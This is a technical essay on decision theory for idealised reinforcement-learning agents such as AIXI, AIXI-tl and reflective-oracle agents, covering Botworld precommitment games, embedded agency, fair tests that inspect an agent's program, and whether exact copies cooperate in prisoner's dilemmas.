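Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), wanted a game that AIXI-tl would lose no matter how long it trained. He set it in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots move around, pick up and drop objects, and inspect one another's programs. Each robot carries a small computer whose memory is a row of numbered registers. One register holds the program, one the input and one the output. Botworld carries out whatever command is in the output register.

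The grid has two cells, and a game lasts five steps. The player supplies the program for a robot called Rob, which starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and with shields that stop Rob from destroying it in time. The player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega will swap its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has visibly bound itself to the trade.

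1. Rob moves right, into Omega's cell.
2. Rob waits while Omega reads its first eight registers. They must hold a short program that will issue the command to drop the cargo on the next step and then do nothing else for that step.
3. Rob drops the $1 cargo and Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Rob's waiting loop ends and hands control to other code, which picks up the $100 cargo.
5. Rob moves left and finishes at home with $100.

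Omega can't run a program as large as AIXI-tl to find out what Rob will do, so it only checks whether the registers have the required contents. It turns away some honest robots, but it never trades with a robot that could back out.

Suppose Rob runs AIXI-tl, which controls only what goes into the output register. The registers that Omega reads hold parts of AIXI-tl itself, and no output will replace them with the short program. Even when Soares lets the robots play repeatedly, with Rob's memory carried forward from one game to the next, AIXI-tl never gets the $100. The most it can do is stay at home with its $1. Soares adds that full AIXI would do no better in an uncomputable version of Botworld.

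Soares published a small program that wins. One reader objected that it wins because its author knew the rules of the game, not because it lacks AIXI-tl's separation between agent and environment. The reader argued that an agent that could edit its own code but started out ignorant would probably replace itself with something useless long before it learned what Omega wanted. It could succeed only if editing itself was too hard to do by accident.

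Soares had already conceded that his program was a fixed routine and not a rational agent. It shows that some program can get the $100. He claimed that AIXI-tl can't get the reward even by luck, whereas an ideal self-modifying agent should work out Omega's demand after enough repetitions, especially since Rob can read Omega's code. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an agent, or whether an agent that chose its own next program would keep a model of its environment. So his answer meets only half of the objection, because although AIXI-tl can't win, nobody has produced a learner that can.

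Other readers blamed the device that turns AIXI-tl's output bits into the robot's actions. Any robot that runs AIXI-tl needs such a device, and a bad one can defeat any program. For example, a robot whose device can't express "move right" also loses this game, however clever its program is. One reader proposed a device that treats AIXI-tl's output as a complete new program for Rob, saves a backup of AIXI-tl, runs the new program, and then restores the backup. To keep the robot from wrecking itself, the new program must be in a language in which every program halts, and it can't touch the backup. Omega checks only the first eight registers, so the backup could sit in a later one, and this robot could apparently learn to win.

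Soares replied that AIXI-tl is formally no longer AIXI-tl once its output can rewrite its code, so the theorems about it no longer apply. That is true of an agent wired directly to its own program, but the backup scheme restores AIXI-tl intact before each new decision. He is still right about the more modest conclusion that an AIXI-tl inside the world is not automatically better than every other program of the same length and speed. Hutter never proved that it was, since his theorem covers only programs that provably do not overrate their own performance.

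The precommitment game differs from the clone challenge because the usual setup doesn't let AIXI-tl make the winning move. In the clone challenge, AIXI-tl can cooperate with its copy by outputting a single bit, so if it defects, the fault lies in how it chooses.

### Waste heat

Soares agreed that few real opponents will read a robot's registers, so he described a variant in which the agent's heat reveals its computation. The agent, Rob, can cooperate or exploit, but it must do a long calculation to find out how to exploit. Omega can cooperate or defect. Rob's payoff is listed first.

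| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rob cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Rob exploits** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if and only if Rob heats up. A sensible Rob stays cool, cooperates and gets 2. AIXI-tl runs all its candidate programs in every cycle, so it always heats up and gets 1.

AIXI-tl's beliefs need not be wrong here. It could learn that Omega always defects, and given the searching it does, 1 is the most it can get. A reader suggested adding a heat sensor to the agent's inputs. AIXI-tl could then observe its own temperature, but as Soares pointed out, it has no way to skip the search for a few rounds.

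Another reader thought Rob might do better by running hot on purpose. If Rob does heavy calculations in every round but usually cooperates, Omega learns nothing from its temperature. Suppose Rob exploits in a fraction $x$ of the rounds. An Omega that cooperates anyway gets $2(1-x)$ on average, which is more than the 1 it gets from defecting as long as $x$ is below one half. Rob gets $2+x$. An AIXI-tl is already in this position, because its search takes the same effort whatever it decides. Soares answered that he meant an Omega openly committed to punishing heat, and the tactic fails against that opponent.

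One critic objected that people would fail these games too, since nobody can rewrite their brain by force of will or stop it from giving off heat. Someone else suggested a bath of ice water and a dose of sodium thiopental to deal with the heat. Soares thought human limits were irrelevant to an ideal agent. But they matter if the games are meant as challenges of Yudkowsky's kind, because he required that a human win. An uploaded human with write access to its own memory might win the precommitment game, though editing one's own mind to satisfy Omega would be dangerous.

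### Doubting one's own control

Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes a failure that needs no opponent. An agent A that approximates AIXI runs on a computer inside an indestructible box. Wire W1 brings its percepts in, and wire W2 carries its actions out. The universe outside obeys simple laws that A can discover. A program that describes the universe needs another 10,000 bits to pick out the signals on the two wires.

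Christiano first supposes that A can do perfect induction. Two programs then predict everything A sees:

- **Model 1** simulates the universe, but sets the voltage on W2 to whatever A outputs.
- **Model 2** simulates the universe, including the computer in the box, and ignores A's output. The simulated computer produces the right voltages on W2 by itself.

The two models always predict the same percepts, because A's real output always matches what its hardware does. Both are correct when W2 is intact, so A can't tell them apart by checking W2, as one reader thought it could. They differ only in what they predict would happen if A output something else. Model 2 doesn't need to specify how A's output takes over W2, which Christiano estimates saves around 10,000 bits. That would give Model 2 about $10^{3010}$ times as much weight as Model 1. A has learned the physics of its world, which already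 predicts its outputs, so it concludes that its choices change nothing.

Under Model 2, every action has the same value, so Model 2 has no influence on which action A picks. Christiano argues that stranger programs, rather than Model 1, then determine A's choice. In his deliberately silly example, Model 3 agrees with Model 2 except that A receives a large reward if it ever outputs a particular string of 19 bits. If this exception takes 200 bits to write, Model 3 outweighs Model 1 by a factor of $2^{9800}$, so A outputs the string. When no reward comes, A moves on to a model that rewards a different string. There are 524,288 strings of 19 bits alone. Christiano doesn't expect A to work through them in order, but he does expect programs of this sort to make its behaviour arbitrary.

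A reader replied that the strange programs should cancel, because for every program that adds a reward after a given string, another of about the same length subtracts the same amount. Christiano thought it wildly unlikely that everything would cancel, and the precision required supports his view. For Model 1 to determine the agent's choice, the strange programs would have to balance to within about one part in $10^{2950}$. If "subtract" takes one bit more than "add" on the chosen universal machine, half of the effect remains. Rewards also have an upper limit, so an agent that is already doing well has more to lose than to gain.

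The assumption of perfect induction is easier to challenge. One reader observed that to use Model 2, A has to simulate a universe in which A is using Model 2, which requires simulating A again, and so on without end. If A is a perfect inductor, Model 2 doesn't exist, because no program can compute A. The argument can therefore apply only to approximations. Christiano accepts that an approximation can't simulate itself, but points out that he can't simulate his own brain either and still believes physics governs it.

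Christiano also explains how an approximate agent might escape. It can quickly check that Model 1 sets W2 correctly, but it has time to check only a few of the bits that Model 2 predicts. If it treats each unchecked bit as a coin toss, Model 2 loses one bit of credibility per unchecked bit and has lost its advantage after 10,000 of them. Christiano doubts that this would last. A sensible reasoner would give some fixed probability, say 1 in 1,000, to the hypothesis that Model 2 gets every bit right, which lowers its credibility by only about 10 bits in total. The agent might also watch its own circuits at work, or its designers might have built in the knowledge that its outputs come from an algorithm.

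Readers also questioned the 10,000 bits, since AIXI's environment programs don't have to explain the actions they receive. If W2 just feeds A's output back to it, "repeat the last action" is a far shorter program than a simulation of the universe. A later commenter, evidently Cole Wyeth, concludes that the argument applies mainly where something can corrupt the agent's actions, or to a redefined AIXI that predicts actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) focus on such a redefined agent in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. For the original AIXI, Christiano's saving depends on assuming one type of world. A program that models only the agent's surroundings, and reads its actions, may well be shorter than one that models the agent too. Nothing in AIXI's formula guarantees this, so Christiano has found a real gap, but he hasn't shown that it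 will cause the agent to fail.

In the twin dilemma, a program like Model 2 computes both copies' moves from physics and gives cooperation and defection the same value, so other hypotheses have to break the tie. One of Christiano's readers described a more helpful hypothesis, which contains the agent's program and the world's program. It takes a proposed action and works out what reward would follow *logically* if the agent's program produced that action. In a game against a copy, it would change both moves together. An AIXI that believed this hypothesis would act on updateless decision theory, which proposes choosing as if selecting the output of one's program wherever that program runs. The reader thought that some history of training might produce this belief but couldn't say whether it would arise unaided. Christiano doubted that it could. In the simple twin dilemma, the reader's hypothesis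 also predicts the same moves as the copying hypothesis, which is much shorter and so has much more weight.

### Telling a test from a grudge

For any given agent, someone can build an environment in which it loses. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that contains the agent's code and gives one particular agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1 forever. No reward-seeking agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments that contain its code, even in the long run. The diagonal environment in the proof that AIXI is uncomputable is also built against one agent. Soares acknowledged that anyone can build such an environment, but said that his game did not single out AIXI-tl.

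Even-handedness is one requirement that helps distinguish a fair test from one that targets a particular agent. A test is *even-handed* if its rule refers to the program of whichever agent is being tested. The diagonal environment fails this requirement because its designer writes AIXI's policy into it in advance, so a different agent placed in it would still face a rule about AIXI.

Besides being even-handed, a test should be *choice-based*, meaning that two programs that would make the same choices in every situation always get the same reward. The rule "Reward contestants whose programs have an even number of bits" is even-handed, since it has a blank and applies to everyone, but it doesn't test anything. A choice-based test can still look inside a program to find out what it would choose.

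### Environments that consult the agent

Several choice-based tests that look inside the contestant come from Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary environment computes the next percept from the history alone, but an extended environment takes the agent as a second input:

$$x_{n+1}=\mu(\pi,\;x_1y_1\ldots x_ny_n)$$

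Here $x$ stands for percepts, $y$ for actions and $\pi$ for the agent, which is a function from histories to actions. The environment can therefore run $\pi$ on any history and base the next reward on the resulting action. Ordinary learning programs can run in these environments without modification. Rewinding an ordinary environment to try a different path would not achieve the same thing, because the agent would remember the first path. The definition also requires that any two programs for the same agent get the same percepts, which makes these environments choice-based.

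In one example, the Tempting Button, a button appears in the agent's room on a random quarter of the turns. When there is a button, the reward is 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. When there is no button, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment runs the agent on the same history with a button added to the latest observation, and the reward is −1 if the agent would push it and 1 if it wouldn't.

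Whenever the agent sees a button, pushing it earns more reward and has no later consequences. But an agent that always pushes gets 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, while one that never pushes gets −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. An agent that pushes with probability $p$ gets $0.5-p$. As in the twin dilemma, an agent does worse overall by always taking the action that looks better at the time.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard reinforcement learners for 100,000 steps on each of five random seeds. Q is a simple value-based learner, and the others are well-known methods that use neural networks. The last column applies the formula above, assuming the simulated agent pushes as often as the real one.

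| Learner | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

Tossing a coin would average 0, so all four did worse than chance. They learned which actions are rewarded when a button is present, which is what these methods are designed to learn. In a room without a button, they received rewards that did not depend on their actions there, and they could not tell from their observations that the rewards depended on what they would do elsewhere.

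The same library of environments includes one that shows the agent statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and rewards it for judging them correctly. Another makes the agent compete against its own decision function in a prediction game. That is close to a clone challenge, but the game is adversarial, so the players have no reason to cooperate.

### The reality check

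Alexander and colleagues propose a simple change, which they call a reality check, that should help some agents in worlds like these. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action recorded in its history. If it would have, it acts as before; otherwise it freezes, repeating the first action it would have taken. They compare the agent to someone who wonders whether he is dreaming. They also prove that the change doesn't affect the agent's behaviour in ordinary environments, where the recorded actions are always its own and it therefore never freezes.

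The benefit shows up in an environment that rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. After each action, this environment runs the agent on the same history with every past reward set to 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it would have taken the same action, and −1 otherwise. An ordinary learner struggles here because the right action depends on what it would have learned if every past reward had been 0.

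A learner's actions depend on its rewards, so the history with the rewards erased eventually contains an action that the agent would not have taken on such a history. With the reality check, the simulated agent detects this mismatch and repeats its first action from then on. The environment then rewards that one action and punishes all the others, a pattern that any competent learner can pick up.

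To test this in a harder setting, Alexander and colleagues combined the environment with CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. With each movement of the cart, the learner also chose a second action, and it received a penalty if that action broke the extended environment's rule. They ran DQN and PPO with and without the reality check for 10,000 episodes, and repeated the experiment ten times. They ran the same test with an environment that rewards the agent for acting as if its learning rate, which controls how strongly new experience changes its behaviour, were half its real value. The reality check significantly improved both learners in both tasks.

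Whether this makes an agent more self-reflective is debatable. The modified agent does examine its own past decisions, but it gains mainly by making its imaginary behaviour so simple that the environment becomes easy to predict. It doesn't find out what the original agent would have done. The modification is also unlikely to help with the Tempting Button, which changes only the latest observation. Every recorded action is still one that the agent really took, so the agent never freezes. Against a copy, the modification has no effect, because the copy sees the true history.

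Alexander and colleagues also define an overall score for self-reflection, which adds up an agent's rewards in all computable extended environments whose total rewards stay within fixed limits, giving simpler ones more weight:

$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. This weighting offers another answer to the worry about grudges. A world built against one agent must include a description of that agent, so if the agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, the world usually takes about as many and gets almost no weight. This protects AIXI-tl less than most agents, because its program is short.

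The weights depend on the choice of universal machine, as they do for AIXI. Alexander and colleagues admit that someone could contrive environments that punish agents for freezing, and that choosing a machine that makes those environments simple would reverse their conclusion about the reality check. They consider such environments unnatural, but concede that they have no definition of a natural machine either.

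### Agents that the world computes

In an extended environment, the world can run the agent, but the real agent still computes its actions somewhere outside. Orseau and Ring remove this last separation in two steps. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can read and alter both. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment decides which program it actually gets. They then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. The agent becomes a region of the world's memory, and the value of its history so far is:

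$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

In this formula, $\pi_t$ is the content of that region at time $t$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible content after what came before. The function $u$ measures how good the history is, and the weights $\gamma_t$ make the total finite. AIXI's formula takes a maximum in every cycle, but this one contains no maximum and no separate actions. The programmers maximise only once, before the start, by choosing the initial program of at most $l$ bits with the highest value, and the laws of the world determine everything after that.

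Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells, and it scores a point for every step in which a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may need to detect and dodge threats.

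Unlike AIXI and AIXI-tl, an agent of this kind can in principle predict changes to its own code. Soares's games also pose no special difficulty for the measure, since heat and register contents are facts about the world like any others. In the twin dilemma, if $\rho$ includes the fact that both machines start with the same program, a program that cooperates is worth 3 a round and one that defects is worth 1, so the cooperating program scores higher on the measure.

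But the measure doesn't specify how an agent should reason to that choice. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they avoid the problem of self-reference. They compute each program's value from outside and pick the best, whether or not that program can reason about itself. A program that cooperates blindly gets the maximum score in the twin dilemma, so the measure doesn't test Yudkowsky's condition about reasoning.

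The objection to Soares's winning program also applies here in another form. Orseau and Ring suggest filling $\rho$ with everything its designers know about the real world, so designers who knew that the precommitment game was coming would choose the hard-coded winner. A hard-coded program loses that advantage when $\rho$ spreads its weight over many different games. The measure also doesn't need a separate rule about fairness, because it weights an environment that penalizes one particular agent by how likely that environment is to be the real one.

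### Which tests are fair?

A single test can't rely on such weights, so it has to be fair in itself.

| Test | Even-handed | Choice-based |
|---|---|---|
| World that pays one named program nothing | No | No |
| Diagonal environment for AIXI | No | Yes |
| Precommitment game | Yes | No |
| Waste heat | Yes | No |
| Half the learning rate | Yes | No |
| Tempting Button | Yes | Yes |
| Clone challenge | Yes | Yes |

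The precommitment game is not choice-based, because two robots that would issue the same commands can get different payoffs, $100 for one and $1 for the other, depending on how they arrange their memory. Soares would reply that the contents of memory are part of what a physical agent does to the world. That is a good reason for an engineer to care about the result, but it means the game tests a machine, including its wiring, rather than how an agent decides.

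Tests that penalize an agent for the waste heat of its computation are harder to judge. Tournament chess also penalizes players for thinking too long, and its clock is generally accepted as fair. The heat test is fair if its purpose is to compare physical machines. It is not a fair objection to AIXI-tl as a theory of choice, because two programs with identical policies can produce different amounts of heat.

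The test based on the learning rate has a similar flaw. Two programs can behave identically even if their learning rates differ or one has no learning rate at all. Alexander and colleagues say they are deliberately vague about what changing an agent's learning rate means.

The Tempting Button meets both requirements, but anyone who thinks only actual behaviour should count will still object to it. Alexander and colleagues prove that extended environments can go further and give different rewards to two agents that always take the same actions in practice. The agents differ only in what they would do after an action that neither ever takes. One environment checks what the agent would do in that case at the outset, and gives one agent a reward of 1 and the other 0.

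In the clone challenge, the copy's move is always the contestant's own move, so the challenge doesn't depend on hypothetical choices. Judged by its payoffs, it is an ordinary environment with one good button and one bad one, the same for every contestant. This answers the objection that a test should depend only on what an agent does. It also largely answers the charge of cherry-picking, since the rule favours no particular program.

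A defender of AIXI-tl can still object that the contestants start with unequal knowledge. The uploaded human has a lifetime of experience, including the experience of being one of many people who think in similar ways. AIXI-tl starts with none, and one of Soares's readers protested that nobody should expect a learning agent to do well in a game it plays once. Another reader made the same complaint about the program that beat Omega. To address it, the organisers would have to train AIXI-tl at length beforehand and decide whether to include games against copies of itself.

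## Does the agent cooperate once it can model its copy exactly?

AIXI has no exact hypothesis for a world with no last cycle that contains another AIXI, so if it fails against a copy, the cause might be ignorance rather than how it decides. One can test these explanations separately by giving the agent an exact model of its copy. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this possible with the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves call it. An agent built on this device can represent its copy perfectly, but it still defects in a single round of the twin prisoner's dilemma.

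### How a reflective oracle answers

The best-known device of this kind is a halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program ever stops. It doesn't let two agents that each have one predict each other, because it can't answer questions about programs that use halting oracles. Copies need an oracle that can answer questions about programs that call that same oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider programs that can toss coins, call an oracle $O$, and output 0 or 1. A query is a pair $(M,p)$, where $M$ is a program and $p$ is a rational probability. It asks, roughly, whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

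$$P(M^O=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p)=1)=1$$

$$P(M^O=1)<p \;\Rightarrow\; P(O(M,p)=0)=1$$

Here $M^O$ is the output of $M$ when it runs with the oracle. If that output is 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle always answers 1 to $(M, 0.6)$ and 0 to $(M, 0.8)$. At $p=0.7$ neither condition applies, so the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query.

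Suppose a program $M$ queries the oracle about itself with $(M, 1/2)$ and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $q$ is above 1/2, $M$ outputs 1 less than half the time. The second condition then requires the oracle to answer 0 every time, which makes $q$ equal to 0.
- If $q$ is below 1/2, $M$ outputs 1 more than half the time. The first condition then requires the oracle to answer 1 every time, which makes $q$ equal to 1.
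- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, $M$ outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither condition applies, and the oracle is free to toss a fair coin.

Only the last case is consistent, so $M$ outputs 1 with probability 1/2. An oracle that never randomised would have to use $q=0$ or $q=1$, and either answer would be false. If the program asks about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7 and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

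A program can also use the oracle to estimate another program's output probability without running that program. It first asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then asks about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. Two agents predicting each other by simulation would never finish, because each would be simulating the other's simulation of itself.

Some programs run forever without producing any output. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, let the oracle divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. This gives every program a complete set of output probabilities, although the oracle sets them arbitrarily for a program that never halts.

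### Why such an oracle exists

One oracle has to meet the conditions for infinitely many programs at once, and many of those programs ask about one another. The program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts shows why this is possible. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The two conditions demand the answer 1 when $q$ is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above. If the oracle had to be deterministic, its answer would jump from 1 to 0 without ever matching $q$. But at $q=1/2$ the conditions allow the oracle to answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1, which fills the gap and lets the allowed probability equal $q$.

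The general proof works the same way in infinitely many dimensions. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a table of guessed probabilities that the oracle answers 1 to each query and that each program outputs 1. They count a new table as acceptable given the old one when the new answers obey the two conditions and each program's new probability is the average of the old probabilities for the states it could reach in one step. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some table is acceptable given itself, and that table describes a reflective oracle.

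This proof doesn't provide a way to find the table. Leike and colleagues do, with a search:

1. List all the queries in a fixed order.
2. At stage $k$, guess the oracle's answer probabilities for the first $k$ queries, using only multiples of $2^{-k}$.
3. Run the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and check that the guesses don't violate the conditions so far.
4. If they pass, refine them and add another query. If no refinement works, go back and change an earlier guess.

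The search has only finitely many guesses to try at each stage, so it backtracks to any given stage only finitely often. The guesses eventually settle on a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit computable. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles to decide reliably which programs halt, because an oracle can randomise its answers, which removes the information needed to decide.

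### Putting the agent in its own hypothesis class

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces the ordinary programs in Solomonoff's mixture with programs that can call a reflective oracle. The resulting predictor is also a program with access to the oracle, so its mixture includes worlds that contain it. One such world prints whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, a construction that defeats every computable predictor. The reflective predictor learns to give each bit a probability of 1/2, which is correct because the next bit in that world is random.

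Reflective AIXI applies the same change to an agent that acts. Its hypothesis class contains every environment that a program can compute with access to one fixed reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show in two steps that the agent belongs to a world in this class. First, the weighted mixture of all these environments is itself in the class, whereas Solomonoff's mixture is not computable. Second, the oracle can choose the best action. If actions $a$ and $b$ have values between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

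$$\frac{V(a)-V(b)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. The answer is 1 if $a$ is better and 0 if $b$ is better. When the values are equal, the oracle may randomise, and either action is optimal. Ties are what can keep approximations of the original AIXI from ever settling on an action. Here a tie does no harm, so with the right choice of oracle the agent's policy is limit computable.

The policy is a program with access to the oracle, so the class also includes environments that contain other agents of the same kind. The agent therefore has a grain of truth even when its environment includes a copy of itself.

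John Nachbar's theorem seemed to rule this out for any rich set of strategies. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain which of his assumptions fails. He assumes that for every randomised strategy in the set, there is also a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomised strategy plays with at least some fixed probability. The oracle class contains a strategy that, in round $t$, does the opposite of what the $t$-th program on a list would do. Every deterministic program on the list therefore makes at least one move that this strategy would never make.

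### One round against a copy

Fallenstein and colleagues built their agents in *Reflective Oracles* to follow causal decision theory. Such an agent values an action by what would happen if its own output were replaced by that action while everything else in the world, including any other agent, ran as usual.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let $q$ be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $1+4q$. Divided by 5 to fit the scale from 0 to 1, these values give a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

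$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3q}{5}-\frac{1+4q}{5}+1\right)=\frac{4-q}{10}$$

This value lies between 0.3 and 0.4 for every $q$. The agent queries a reflective oracle about whether the value exceeds 1/2. The oracle must answer 0, so the agent defects. Its copy makes the same query and also defects, so each receives a payoff of 1.

Each agent's model of the world includes the other's program, and each correctly assigns probability 0 to the other cooperating. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. Joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so both agents defect whichever reflective oracle they use.

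An exact model can even leave the agent worse off. The original AIXI might cooperate with its copy because it gives enough weight to the copying hypothesis, which is false but leads to a better outcome. An agent that knows the copy's real program no longer believes that hypothesis, so it loses this reason to cooperate. Reflective AIXI still has the copying hypothesis in its class, since its environments may also depend on the current action. In a one-shot game against an unknown opponent, it could therefore cooperate for the same reason. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor claim only that it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium *if it learns* that it is in a world with other reflective AIXIs.

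The agent cooperates under a different decision rule, even with the same oracle and knowledge. Suppose that when it considers an action, it replaces the output of *both* copies with that action. Cooperating is then worth 3/5 and defecting 1/5, so the comparison program outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle answers 1, and both copies cooperate. Fallenstein and colleagues require only that the agent's model give the true outcome for the action the agent takes. Both ways of replacing outputs meet this requirement here. They differ only in what they predict would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which a reflective oracle does not determine.

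Evidential reasoning also permits cooperation. The LessWrong post *mirix stanford report* defines an evidential equilibrium, in which each player chooses the action that is best given what the action indicates about the other players. This requires a probability for the other player's move even when the agent never takes the action in question. The definition therefore uses a sequence of cases in which unlikely actions have a small, shrinking probability. If joint cooperation has probability $1-\varepsilon$ and joint defection has probability $\varepsilon$, a player who cooperates expects a payoff of 3 and one who defects expects 1, so mutual cooperation is an evidential equilibrium.

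But the result depends on how the unlikely actions are correlated. Suppose both players normally defect and each cooperates by accident with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the other. Cooperating is then worth $3\varepsilon$ and defecting $1+4\varepsilon$, so mutual defection is an equilibrium too. Correlated deviations are more natural for exact copies, because whatever makes one copy deviate makes the other deviate too.

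### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and colleagues also apply reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. AIXI assumes that its later actions will be the best ones, whereas Self-AIXI predicts them with a mixture over policies and chooses the current action that looks best given those predictions. Catt and colleagues assume in their results that the agent's real policy is among the policies it considers, but they didn't construct a class of policies for which this holds. The policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

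Wyeth and colleagues found that one of the published formulas for Self-AIXI does not update the agent's beliefs about its own policy on the action it is considering. They think this was probably unintended, because the formula is inconsistent with the rest of the 2023 paper. Taken literally, the formula would make the agent a kind of one-step causal decision theorist instead of an evidential one.

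Even the corrected agent has no reason to cooperate in one round against a copy that it models exactly. It keeps separate mixtures for its own policy and the environment. Considering cooperation therefore changes its beliefs about what kind of agent it is, but not its beliefs about the environment, which includes the copy. To treat its own move as evidence about the copy's, it would need a single mixture over actions and percepts together, including hypotheses in which one process produces both moves.

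### What the agents learn over many rounds

So far the agents have known which game they were playing and against whom. Leike and colleagues' main theorem is about agents that have to find out. It requires three things:

- A program with access to the reflective oracle can compute the game.
- Programs with access to the same oracle can compute the agents' policies.
- Each policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that in every environment in the class, the expected gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero.

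If these hold, then for any margin $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response to the others approaches 1, so the agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know at the start that other agents exist.

A plain Bayes-optimal agent may fail the third requirement, even though it has a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first player repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. Either could win every round by adjusting to the other, but each has a dogmatic prior in favour of its current pattern. Both act optimally given their beliefs, and neither ever tries a different pattern, which would correct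 those beliefs.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, does what would be best in that environment for a while, and then draws again. Eventually it draws an environment in which departing from its habit is best, so it does so and learns what happens. Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior weights to sum to exactly 1. The usual weights based on program length sum to less, so a draw from them could fail to return any environment.

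They also prove a result for plain Bayesian players that the 2016 paper had suggested without a proper proof. In an infinitely repeated game with known payoffs, where everyone sees everyone's moves, Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole oracle class eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The dogmatic threat of losing all reward doesn't work here because the players know the payoffs. According to the 2016 paper, every player also had to know that the others were Bayesian, but Wyeth and colleagues show that this is unnecessary.

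None of these theorems settles whether copies cooperate, because the repeated prisoner's dilemma has several equilibria. If both players always defect, neither can gain by changing. Suppose both are grudgers, who cooperate until the other defects and then always defect, and each round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. A player who defects gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every later round, so defecting lowers the player's total score if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. At $\gamma=0.9$ the later losses add up to 18. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), warns that convergence therefore doesn't imply cooperation between two Thompson samplers, and that the outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

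A small class of strategies shows how the prior matters. Each strategy cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One of them never defects first. Leike and colleagues point out that a Bayesian player's best reply is always in this class too. If the player thinks the other is about to stop cooperating, it stops just before. Two such players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever. Identical copies share a prior, so if they stop cooperating, they stop in the same round.

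If the game has a known last round, agents that know each other's policies do worse. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents can play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every policy is optimal even after histories that never occur. The ten-round prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium, and in it both agents defect in every round. They defect in round 10 whatever has happened before, so cooperating in round 9 can't earn anything later, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. Each copy scores 10, while two copies of the original AIXI that each believed the other was a grudger could cooperate for nine rounds and score 28.

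### Copies that share their random bits

The convergence theorem assumes that the players choose independently given the history so far. Two Thompson samplers with separate random bits will sometimes draw different environments and make different moves, so each learns to treat the other as a separate player.

In the clone challenge, the copies share their random bits. If they also share the oracle's answers, they always draw the same environment and make the same move. Each copy then has the same experience as if the other player read its move and repeated it. The environment with such a player is in the hypothesis class, and Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in it, so the copies' expected reward approaches the 3 points a round that constant cooperation earns.

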